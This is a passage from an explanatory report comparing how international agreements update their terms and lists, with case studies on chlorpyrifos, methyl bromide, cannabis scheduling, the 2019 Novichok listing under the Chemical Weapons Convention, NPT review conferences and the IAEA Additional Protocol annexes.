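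Six parties (Singapore, the United Kingdom, Thailand, the European Union, Norway and Ethiopia) opted out of the UV-328 listing between December 2024 and February 2025, most of them in the last few days before the deadline. In April, Ethiopia asked the conference to reopen the listing and add a five-year exemption for aircraft. Colombia, Kyrgyzstan and Mexico opposed this, and several other governments worried about the precedent. The International Pollutants Elimination Network objected that an exemption would penalise companies that had already switched to alternatives.

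The conference agreed to the exemption on 9 May 2025 without first sending the request to its review committee. The exemption expires by the end of 2030, and parties using it must report their use every year. In a separate decision, the conference "strongly urges" governments not to use the amendment procedure this way again.

Some flexibility was reasonable, given the tiny quantities and the industry's mistake. The six opt-outs also gave the other parties a practical reason to agree, since an exemption for a few grams per plane might persuade the parties that had opted out to accept the rest of the listing. But the wording about precedent has little force. Any party can still propose an amendment under Article 22, and a company that gave the committee bad information in 2022 would have seen its customers get an exemption in 2025.

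### One pesticide under two rules

Chlorpyrifos allows an unusually direct comparison of the two conventions, because the same governments considered it under both within a few days. The Stockholm parties listed it on 4 May 2025, but the Rotterdam parties gave up trying to list it on 8 May, when Russia objected.

| | Stockholm | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome in May 2025 | Listed | Not listed |
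| Effect of a listing | Parties end production and use, apart from exempted uses | Exporters respect each importer's decision |
| If consensus fails | Three-quarters vote | No vote |
| Exemptions | Certain crop pests, locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, termites and wood borers | None, but importers may still say yes |
| Whom it binds | Parties that do not opt out, and opt-in states that accept | All parties |
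| Time from adoption to effect | About 17 to 19 months | About four months in two earlier cases |

The voting rule is the obvious explanation for the difference, since the weight of the duty should have led to the opposite result. Under Rotterdam, Russia's objection was enough on its own to block the listing. Under Stockholm, Russia would have needed dozens of allies to do the same. It also had no need to oppose the Stockholm listing, because it is one of the 18 opt-in states and the listing will not bind it unless it accepts.

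The decision on another chemical at the same meetings supports this reading. On 29 April, Russia opposed a Stockholm listing for long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, used in products such as semiconductors and waterproof textiles, and called for more research. The conference listed them anyway. There is no report of a vote, so Russia presumably let the decision through. A state has little to gain from forcing a vote it expects to lose if it can stay out of the listing afterwards.

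The comparison can't show that a vote would have been enough to add chlorpyrifos to the Rotterdam list. The Stockholm parties reached agreement by granting exemptions, and a Rotterdam listing has no equivalent. Critics of the Rotterdam list also object to how certification schemes and other bodies use it, which an exemption for termite control would not fix. The memberships differ too, with 186 parties for Stockholm and 167 for Rotterdam according to BRS Conventions' *Making Visible the Invisible* (2025). The comparison also covers only one pesticide. Consensus does not always fail when the two lists overlap, since Rotterdam's parties have listed several chemicals that Stockholm had already covered, including PFOA in 2022.

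Changes take longer to come into effect under the Stockholm approach, as the last row of the table shows. The depositary sent out notices of the 2025 changes on 9 October and 16 December, so the one-year opt-out period ends in October or December 2026, depending on the chemical. Rotterdam's parties rarely agree on changes, but those they do agree on can take effect sooner because there is no opt-out period.

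### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can vote to adjust the limits on a substance that the protocol already covers, and the changes become binding automatically. These limits include how much of the substance a country may produce and when production must end. The parties base adjustments on assessments that expert panels prepare at least every four years. The secretariat circulates a proposal six months before the meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus before voting.

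If that fails, an adjustment needs the support of two thirds of the parties voting, including more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the other countries voting. It then binds every party, with no opt-out, six months after the depositary circulates it, unless the parties choose a different date.

About 150 of the protocol's 198 parties count as developing countries, so they could reach two thirds alone. The double majority stops them from setting limits that most industrialised countries reject. It gives developing countries much less extra protection, because at a full meeting no proposal could reach two thirds without most of their votes. The original 1987 text favoured large users more openly by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The parties agreed to replace that rule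 in 1990, when they were trying to get more developing countries to join.

Parties can add a new substance only by amendment, not by adjustment, and an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil before planting, went through both procedures.

| Decision | What changed for methyl bromide | In force | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
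| Amendment, Copenhagen, November 1992 | Added it to the protocol and froze its use in industrialised countries from 1995 | June 1994, after about 19 months | Parties that ratified |
| Adjustment, Vienna, December 1995 | Set a phase-out date of 2010 for industrialised countries | August 1996, after 8 months | All parties to the 1992 amendment |
| Adjustment, Montreal, September 1997 | Moved that date to 2005 and set 2015 for developing countries | June 1998, after about 9 months | All parties to the 1992 amendment |
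| Amendment, Montreal, September 1997 | Banned trade in it with countries outside the controls | November 1999, after about 26 months | Parties that ratified |

The two decisions of September 1997 came from the same meeting and concerned the same gas. The decision to bring forward a complete phase-out by five years became binding in about nine months. The trade ban took more than two years, and even then it bound only the countries that had ratified it. The timing depended more on the procedure used than on the importance of the change.

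The last column also shows that an adjustment automatically binds a country only if that country has already accepted the duty being tightened. China did not join the 1992 amendment until 2003, so neither adjustment to the methyl bromide limits bound it before then. The practical effect was small because the first limits for developing countries began only in 2002, but it could have been large if China had stayed out for longer.

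The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. They agreed by consensus even on the big changes, such as turning a 50 per cent cut in chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, into a complete phase-out. The voting rule could still have mattered, because a government that knows it can lose a vote may settle earlier. But a fund also paid developing countries' costs, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so the rule probably wasn't the only reason the parties agreed. Nobody knows how a large producer would react to losing a vote on an adjustment.

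Exemptions also loosened these limits. The parties can allow "critical uses" of methyl bromide after the phase-out date, and for 2005 they allowed the United States more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The protocol also exempts treatments that stop pests from spreading through trade.

Automatic binding also raises a question for national law, because an international meeting can change a country's duties without new approval from its legislature. The United States partly dealt with this in advance through the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out schedules if the protocol's schedules become stricter. But decisions on exemptions have less legal force. When an environmental group tried to enforce the agreed limits on critical uses, a federal appeals court ruled in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006) that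 the limits were not binding law in American courts. The court warned that treating them as binding would raise constitutional problems about handing lawmaking to an international body.

### Drug scheduling by simple majority

Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, adopted in 1961, far fewer governments make the decision. The World Health Organization assesses a drug and recommends how strictly to control it. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, then accepts or rejects the recommendation by a simple majority of those voting. The result binds each of the convention's more than 180 parties as soon as that party receives notice. A party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision but cannot opt out.

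In January 2019 the World Health Organization recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV, which lists drugs the convention treats as especially harmful and of little medical value. The Commission postponed its decision twice, then approved the change on 2 December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied and the proposal would have failed.

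A simple majority settled the cannabis question, which consensus would have left open indefinitely, but 27 governments decided for more than 180, most of which had no vote. The related 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances requires two thirds of the Commission's whole membership, or 36 votes, so the cannabis proposal would have fallen nine votes short under its rules. The 1971 treaty also lets a party decline some of the controls on a newly listed substance in exceptional circumstances, if it still applies a minimum set.

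The 2020 decision did little practical harm to the governments that lost the vote. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, which still limits it to medical and scientific purposes, and the convention lets any country be stricter than it requires. Singapore said it was disappointed and kept its own laws. Losing a vote on a tighter rule has more effect, because the outvoted government then has to change what it does at home.

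The 1961 drug convention required Bolivia to abolish the traditional chewing of coca leaf. In 2009 Bolivia proposed deleting that duty under a silence procedure, meaning the change would take effect unless a party rejected it within 18 months. The United States and several other countries objected. Bolivia then left the convention at the start of 2012 and rejoined a year later with a reservation, a formal statement that it did not accept the rules on coca chewing. A third of the parties could have blocked the reservation, but only 15 objected.

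## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention change its list of chemicals?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single government can defeat an amendment to the articles by voting against it, which is more power over the main text than any treaty described so far gives one government. A single government has less power over the list than it would under the Basel, Rotterdam or Stockholm conventions. If it opposes a change to the list, it can delay the change and force a vote, but it cannot veto the change or opt out.

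The convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its Annex on Chemicals lists toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, and it has the strictest controls. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that also have peaceful uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that governments comply.

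The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, stayed the same for 23 years. The parties changed them only after someone used an unlisted nerve agent in an English city in 2018.

### The two tracks of Article XV

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may propose an amendment to the articles. Within 30 days of its circulation, at least a third of the parties, now 65, must support considering it. An Amendment Conference must then adopt it with the votes of a majority of all the parties, now 97, and no votes against. The amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained or were absent, 30 days after every party that voted for it has ratified it.

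Every government that votes for an amendment must ratify it before it takes effect, so one stalled legislature can hold it up indefinitely. A government that supports an amendment but doubts that its parliament will ratify it would therefore help more by abstaining, provided that 97 others vote yes. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes the list change agreed in 2019 as the first modification of any sort to the treaty, so the parties had never completed an amendment of this kind by 2020.

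The second track is for administrative and technical changes to the annexes. Every change to the Annex on Chemicals follows it. The drafters kept a few sensitive parts of the other annexes off this track, including the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory. Each step has a deadline:

1. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW and passes it on to all parties.
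2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its consequences for the convention.
3. Within 90 days, the Executive Council, on which 41 parties sit, recommends that the parties adopt or reject the proposal.
4. A silence procedure follows. The recommendation becomes final if no party objects within 90 days of receiving it.
5. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a vote, decides at its next session. If it can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough.
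6. An approved change takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

The Convention doesn't make fully clear whether the Council's 90 days start with the proposal or with the Director-General's evaluation. In the nerve agent case, the Council acted in January 2019, exactly 90 days after the first proposal. If the period starts with the proposal, as that timing suggests, an unopposed change takes 90 days to reach a recommendation, 90 to pass the silence procedure and 180 to take effect, for a total of 360 days plus any time lost in sending notices. If the period starts only after a full 60-day evaluation, the total is 420 days. A quick evaluation would shorten the first stage, but the silence period can't be shortened.

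Under Article XV an evaluation is due in two months, whereas one of the Stockholm committee's reviews took ten years.

A single party can object whether the Council recommends adopting a proposal or rejecting it. Objecting to a recommended rejection sends the proposal to the Conference, so the 41 governments on the Council can't reject a proposal by themselves. Parties made both kinds of objection in 2019.

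### Why the list had a gap

Novichoks are several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to include them while negotiating the convention, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and publicising a new class of weapon. The original Schedule 1 therefore omitted them.

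Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the chemical structures of Novichok agents in 2009. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into the subject in 2011 but could not verify the published claims, according to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, wrote the study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

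On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. The British government accused Russia, which denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical. The Director-General asked the advisory board for a report on new nerve agents and asked governments to share what they knew. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent scientific papers and patents, many of which it had already cited to suggest that Western countries had invented the agents.

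So the experts had to assess chemicals that the best-informed governments kept quiet about, since publishing the details of a nerve agent may help someone make it. Pesticide reviews don't usually have this difficulty, because a government that has banned a pesticide wants others to know why. The board could not establish which of the published structures were really Novichoks, but it still advised the parties to consider changing the schedules.

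Governments also lost some time because they misunderstood the procedure. At a Council meeting on 4 April 2018, Guatemala asked whether the poisoning might lead to a change under Article XV. Two weeks later, Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change. But only a party to the Convention can propose one, and according to Kelle, the two governments did not fully understand this. Neither submitted a proposal until October.

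### From Salisbury to a new Schedule 1

The dates below come mainly from Kelle and the adopting decision, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The second column shows the number of days since the first formal proposal.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | – | Nerve agent attack in Salisbury |
| 30 June 2018 | – | Second exposure in nearby Amesbury, which kills Dawn Sturgess |
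| 16 October 2018 | 0 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals |
| 30 November 2018 | 45 | Russia submits a rival package of five proposals |
| 14 December 2018 | 59 | The Director-General evaluates the joint proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | 90 | The Council recommends adopting the joint proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | 132 | The Council rejects the Russian package |
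| 9 April 2019 | 175 | Russia objects to the first recommendation, and Burundi to the second |
| 27 November 2019 | 407 | The Conference adopts the joint proposal and four of the Russian proposals by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | 420 | The Director-General notifies the parties |
| 7 June 2020 | 600 | The changes take effect for all parties |

Russia "disassociated" itself from the Council's decision on the joint proposal but did not formally object, so the Council could still act by consensus. Six weeks later, the Council rejected Russia's own package of five proposals. The OPCW's staff had found that four met the criteria for Schedule 1 but that the fifth might not. *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) cites a Canadian diplomat as saying that Russia refused to remove the fifth proposal.

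Russia then objected to the joint proposal about five days before the silence period ended. By waiting, it could first see what happened to its own package. Burundi's objection the same day put Russia's package back under consideration, so the Conference had to deal with both.

Without the Russian objection, the joint proposal would have taken effect around the middle of October 2019. The objection delayed it by about eight months, mostly because the parties had to wait for the Conference's annual session in late November. A government that objected just after an annual session could cause a longer delay, unless the Conference held a special session before the next one.

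In June 2018, a special session of the Conference approved a British proposal, opposed by Russia, to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The proposal needed two thirds of the votes and passed by 82 to 24, according to Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018). That was 77 per cent in favour, so Russia had good reason to expect another defeat if it forced a vote on the nerve agents.

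On 30 April 2019, Russia offered to merge the two sets of proposals into a single compromise. The three sponsors of the other set refused and insisted that the Conference decide on each set separately. In September, Russia withdrew its fifth proposal. At the end of November, the Conference adopted both sets together, in separate decisions. According to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia had dropped its opposition after the other parties accepted its additions.

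The possibility of a vote probably explains much of this, as it may for adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. But the sponsors also had a reason to prefer consensus. They could probably have won a vote, but Russia could then have described the new entries as a Western list. They gave up little by accepting the four remaining Russian proposals, because the Director-General's evaluation had found nothing wrong with them.

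### What each side gained

The joint proposal covered two families of Novichok agents, one of which includes the agent reportedly used in Salisbury. The sponsors described both families very broadly. Each description lets four positions in the molecule vary and allows a group of up to ten carbon atoms at each one.

Kelle calculates that this covers about 300 billion molecules, not counting salts or groups that contain rings. There are 879 possible groups without rings that have one to ten carbon atoms. Two of the positions can hold any of these groups or a single hydrogen atom, which gives 880 choices for each. The other two positions can hold only the 879 groups and are interchangeable, so there are 879 × 880 ÷ 2, or 386,760, different pairs. The total is therefore 880 × 880 × 386,760. With rings and salts included, the number has no theoretical limit.

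A description this broad prevents a weapons maker from evading the list by adding a carbon atom or two to a chemical. Russia complained that it would also cover chemicals of fairly low toxicity. It probably does, but this does little harm because the Scientific Advisory Board found no commercial use for any of the families it reviewed. A similarly broad description of a pesticide family would cover products that farmers buy.

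Russia's package was much narrower:

- The first two proposals covered seven chemicals from the same two families. All seven already fell within the joint proposal, so the OPCW absorbed them into the sponsors' entries and added Russia's examples.
- The third covered one further Novichok agent.
- The fourth covered two families of carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons.
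- The fifth, which Russia withdrew, covered 14 chemicals that some Western publications had linked to the name Novichok. Kelle considers them unlikely to have been used in Salisbury, because chemicals of this type should break down quickly in water.

The sponsors achieved their main aim, to put the Salisbury agent and related chemicals under inspection. Russia's gains were mostly political. The Conference adopted Russian proposals alongside Western ones, Schedule 1 now includes chemicals from an American research programme, and the word "Novichok" does not appear in the schedules.

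### What the parties left out

In April 2020, before the changes had taken effect, Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out several gaps. The third Russian proposal had listed a single molecule rather than its chemical family, so a slightly altered version would not be covered. The parties had also left out many carbamates and another Novichok family that Mirzayanov had described.

In August 2020, less than three months after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. At Germany's request, the OPCW analysed samples from him and found a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. Its structure combined features of the sponsors' second family and the single molecule that Russia had proposed. This matches the Novichok family that Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended adding four months before the poisoning.

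Kelle rightly concludes from the Navalny case that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated. The case also supports a narrower criticism, that the parties left open a gap outside experts had already identified. They could have closed it with a description like those in the joint proposal, but they would have had to restart the procedure and wait at least another year.

The 2019 decisions still seem to be the only changes to the schedules, although governments in the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemicals, have added Novichok precursors to their own list. The Conference opened on 23 November 2026, and its business for the week included the budget, elections to the Council and a report on implementation, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* by the Russian news agency TASS. TASS did not mention any proposal to change the schedules.

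The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* said in October 2026 that Russia had "highly likely" used the toxin epibatidine to poison Navalny in 2024. The case may have exposed another gap in Schedule 1, which names only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

### A ban that doesn't depend on the list

The poisonings were illegal despite these gaps because the convention defines its ban by purpose instead of by a list, an approach called a general-purpose criterion. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its effect on life processes. It counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Both provisions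 appear in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021).

A laboratory that keeps a few grams of an unlisted nerve agent to test gas masks can plausibly claim a permitted purpose. Several tonnes would be inconsistent with that purpose, so the chemical would be a weapon even though it isn't on any schedule. The parties don't have to list it first, because the convention's definition of a chemical weapon already covers chemicals that nobody has yet made.

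The schedules identify the chemicals that governments must declare and that inspectors check. According to their introduction, reprinted in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Adding the Novichok agents therefore created no new ban on using them, but it gave new duties to governments whose laboratories work with them.

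OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out governments' duties for the newly listed chemicals. From 7 June 2020, governments had to notify the OPCW of any transfer of these chemicals to another party. By 2 October they had to declare the work they planned for 2021, and by 31 March 2021 the work they had done since the listing took effect. The OPCW would inspect newly declared facilities as soon as possible. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt from these requirements.

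The Convention has a procedure for changing the list but no transition rules for those affected, so the OPCW's staff had to work out some of the deadlines. Governments normally have to report changes to a declared facility 180 days in advance. If the OPCW had applied that rule strictly, laboratories already working with the newly listed chemicals might have had to stop for six months. The staff decided that the work could continue as long as governments reported it by the October deadline.

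The new duties also were not retroactive, so a government did not have to declare a facility it had dismantled before the listing took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, chemists had first developed Novichoks. Costanzi and Koblentz noted that if Russia finished by June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under the new entries. Russia's objection gave it eight more months to finish the demolition, though that doesn't prove it objected for this reason.

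The general-purpose criterion is much harder to enforce than a list. An inspector can check whether a chemical is on Schedule 1, but has to infer what its owner intends to do with it. Even the schedules can be difficult to apply. Many entries describe a family of molecules, and Kelle points out that officials who aren't chemists may struggle to tell whether a substance belongs to it.

A general ban also doesn't establish who broke it. In October 2021, the United Kingdom and 44 other parties questioned Russia about the Navalny poisoning under the convention's procedure for clarifying doubts. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address the questions, and accused four European governments of misusing the convention. By November, the number of parties asking had risen to 55. They could have gone further and demanded a challenge inspection, but when Kelle wrote in 2022, they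 seemed to have decided against it.

Kelle still wants the parties to reaffirm the criterion and make clear that it covers assassinations as well as wars between states. This would not broaden the legal definition, which already covers any harmful use, but it might make governments more willing to act on it.

### A change by interpretation

In 2021 the Conference extended the convention's practical reach without amending its articles or schedules. Article II permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control by domestic police, so a government could argue that its police were allowed to subdue people by spraying them with powerful sedatives or painkillers, such as fentanyl.

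The Scientific Advisory Board had found that these chemicals, which act on the central nervous system, are not riot control agents. Riot control agents such as tear gas irritate the senses, and the effects wear off. A drug such as fentanyl can be safe when a doctor controls the dose, but it has a very low margin of safety as an aerosol. The aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and police who want a rapid effect have to use a strong dose. The board noted that earlier police use of such chemicals had caused deaths.

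Australia, Switzerland and the United States initiated a decision on the aerosolized use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). The decision eventually had 52 sponsors. According to a US government report reproduced by Iran Watch, the American effort stemmed partly from concern that Russia and Iran were developing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

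The Executive Council recommended the text in March 2021, and the Conference adopted it on 1 December by 85 votes to 10. The decision records an understanding that using these chemicals as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". A government can no longer rely on the law enforcement exception for this use, so munitions designed to release the chemicals as aerosols would count as chemical weapons. The decision needed no ratification and set no waiting period.

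Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the text did not name the chemicals it was meant to ban, and said about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and other fields, TASS reported. This objection is weak because the decision covers only aerosols used for law enforcement and expressly does not affect other permitted purposes. If the decision had listed specific drugs, police forces could also have switched to one that was not on the list.

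Russia had a better argument about procedure. Shulgin said the decision went against the convention, and another Russian diplomat said it would open the way to "arbitrary interpretations". The 85 governments in favour were only 44 per cent of the parties. If they had proposed the same sentence as an amendment to Article II, it would have fallen 12 votes short of the required majority of all parties, and any one of the ten votes against would have been enough to defeat it.

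Supporters can answer that they were only clarifying what the article already meant. The definition requires the type of chemical to suit the purpose, and a spray that can easily kill the people it is supposed to subdue doesn't suit policing. The Conference can also decide questions about the convention that the Council brings to it. But a government that voted no can still argue that it relied on the exception when it ratified the treaty and that a majority may not narrow it. The decision does not settle that dispute. The listing of the Novichok agents has a clearer legal basis, because Article XV expressly makes such changes binding on every party.

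The 2021 decision requires the Scientific Advisory Board to keep the subject under review, because the understanding rests on "the current state of scientific and technological progress". The Board must report on it at least at every Review Conference, the special session at which the parties examine how the convention is working. The next is due in 2028.

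## How do nuclear agreements change their terms?

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have never amended it, which would usually require the consent of more than 30 specific governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can far more easily update two lists its inspectors rely on, because its 35-member board can approve the changes alone, but by 2023 the board had never done so. The United States and Russia changed parts of New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, through a small joint commission, but the commission stopped working when Russia stopped taking part.

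### The vetoes in Article VIII

The NPT took effect in 1970 and has about 190 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. The procedure for changing the treaty is in Article VIII of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office:

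1. Any party may propose an amendment, which the depositary governments circulate to the rest.
2. If at least a third of the parties ask for a conference, about 64 governments, the depositaries must call one.
3. A majority of all the parties, at least 96, must approve the amendment. The majority must include every nuclear-weapon state and every other party that sat on the IAEA's board on the day the proposal went out.
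4. A majority of all the parties must then ratify it, again including every one of those governments. It binds only the parties that ratify.

The rule therefore requires both an ordinary majority and unanimity within a smaller group, any member of which can also defeat an amendment by failing to ratify it. All five nuclear-weapon states normally sit on the 35-member board, so the group has at most 35 members. It is slightly smaller when India or Pakistan has a seat, because neither has joined the NPT. In 1999 the IAEA's members agreed to enlarge the board to 43, which could create eight more vetoes, but two thirds of the members must accept the change before it takes effect. That had not happened by 2024, according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*.

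Governments on both sides of the treaty's main dispute can veto amendments. States that want a deadline for nuclear disarmament would need the votes of all five countries that would have to disarm, and if those five wanted stricter inspections, they would need the vote of every non-nuclear party on the board. Many governments probably also fear that reopening one article would invite proposals to weaken others.

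The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Some governments consider the cutoff date outdated, but most parties seem content to keep it, because moving it would reward countries for building a bomb.

### Review conferences as a substitute

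Article VIII also provides for a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working. The parties use these meetings to agree by consensus on what the treaty requires and what to do next. The results matter politically but are not legally binding, according to Inside Justice's *NPT RevCon 2005 Ends Without Consensus* (2005). The 2010 conference, for example, adopted an action plan on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear technology. Godsberg called it a real achievement in *NPT RevCon ends with a consensus Final Document*, but noted that the negotiators had watered down much of the language.

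The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made one decision with full legal force, in 1995, when they extended the treaty permanently. Its original term was 25 years, and Article X let a majority of the parties extend it. The decision, reproduced by America's Best History, records that a majority supported permanent extension. It bound every party without ratification. Because the treaty already provided for this choice, no government could use the Article VIII veto against it. But governments unhappy with the pace of disarmament can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, because it has no renewal date.

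The conferences have since become less productive. Inside Justice counted three failures by 2005, and the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 also failed, making six out of eleven. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant its forces had occupied.

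In 2026 the parties negotiated for four weeks and adopted no outcome document. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided on 22 May not to put the eight-page draft forward. No government therefore had to object to it formally. One paragraph of the draft stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran rejected the paragraph and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

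Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes a deadlock over a single regional issue and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Avoiding them may not be enough to produce agreement. Viet said more than one section had caused difficulties, and six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Negotiators had also already removed a good deal from the text. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* reports that the last draft no longer accused Iran of non-compliance or mentioned North Korea's nuclear programme.

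The treaty stays in force, as do the conclusions of earlier conferences. According to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), the failed draft would mostly have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. So the parties lost little text, but they have gone 16 years without agreeing on anything new. They have also failed to fix the review process. A working group on strengthening the reviews could not reach consensus on its conclusions (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), and none of the three preparatory meetings before 2026 agreed on substance.

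### The lists in the Additional Protocol

Inspections have changed much more than the treaty that requires them. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) explains that safeguards agreements describe the inspectors' work in functional terms, which apply to any nuclear technology. After inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s, the IAEA wanted more information and access than those agreements gave it. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can accept on top of its safeguards agreement. About three quarters of the roughly 180 states with full safeguards agreements had accepted it by 2023.

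The protocol has two lists, each tied to a reporting duty. Annex I lists 15 activities, such as making rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and a state must report every year where it carries them out and on what scale. Annex II lists equipment and materials made for nuclear use. A state must report its exports of these every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them. If trade data show an unreported export, inspectors have a reason to ask about it.

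The drafters expected both lists to need regular updating. Some governments wanted every change to require approval from each state or from the IAEA's General Conference, in which all members sit. Others thought this too cumbersome. Belgium proposed the compromise that became Article 16(b), which lets the board amend the lists on the advice of a working group of experts open to any IAEA member. Each amendment takes effect in every state's protocol four months later, with no ratification or opt-out, so that all states report against the same lists.

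The experts would normally work by consensus, but the board can reject or rewrite their advice. The board can decide most questions by a simple majority of those voting, so in principle 18 governments could change the reporting duties of more than 100 states within months.

### A power left unused

Goodman and Stern found that nobody had made a formal proposal under Article 16(b) by 2023, and none seems to have followed since. Annex II began as a copy of a list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. The group has since added at least ten items to its list, four of them in 1997, the year the board approved the protocol. One entry in Annex II still defines reactor coolant pumps by an American engineering standard that has since changed. In *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, Mayhew (2023) warns that exporters might therefore fail to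 report pumps built to newer codes. He examined 38 technologies missing from the lists and presented 12 as cases worth considering.

Some of the gaps date from the original negotiations. In one of Mayhew's 12 cases, tritium extraction, governments disagreed about whether to list facilities that recover the gas, which is used in some nuclear weapons. The chair proposed adopting only the items everyone accepted and noted that the board could add others later. This easy procedure helped negotiators finish in 1997 because they could put off their disputes, but nobody was required to return to them.

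The only serious attempt at a review failed before it reached Article 16(b). The IAEA's board set up a committee in 2005 to find ways to strengthen safeguards, and the agency's staff suggested that it recommend an expert group on the annexes. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committee could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew attributes this failure partly to the politics that drove the committee from the start.

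Sevini and colleagues give two further reasons: the staff and the member states would each prefer the other to make the first move, and some governments may fear having to rewrite their national laws. Disuse has also made the procedure harder to use. Goodman and Stern say that governments now see what was meant to be a simple step as a "significant hurdle", and Mayhew worries that using the procedure could itself become a political act.

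The same board had updated a similar list in 1994 and 1996. That list belonged to a voluntary reporting scheme, and the staff proposed both changes. Binding duties may have made governments more cautious, or the staff may have lost interest in the voluntary list once the protocol replaced it. Goodman and Stern suggest reviving the scheme and updating its list first, as a trial for Annex II.

Mayhew's own proposal is a regular review by the board, whether or not it leads to changes. This seems the most useful of the proposals. If reviews were scheduled, no government would have to explain why it was raising the subject. A review could also remove entries. Nuclear-grade graphite, for example, has become much easier to obtain, so inspectors may no longer learn much from reports on it. However, a review would not overcome real opposition, and the committee of 2005 suggests there was some.

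### A commission for two countries

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers. It also created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where delegations from the two countries settled practical problems.

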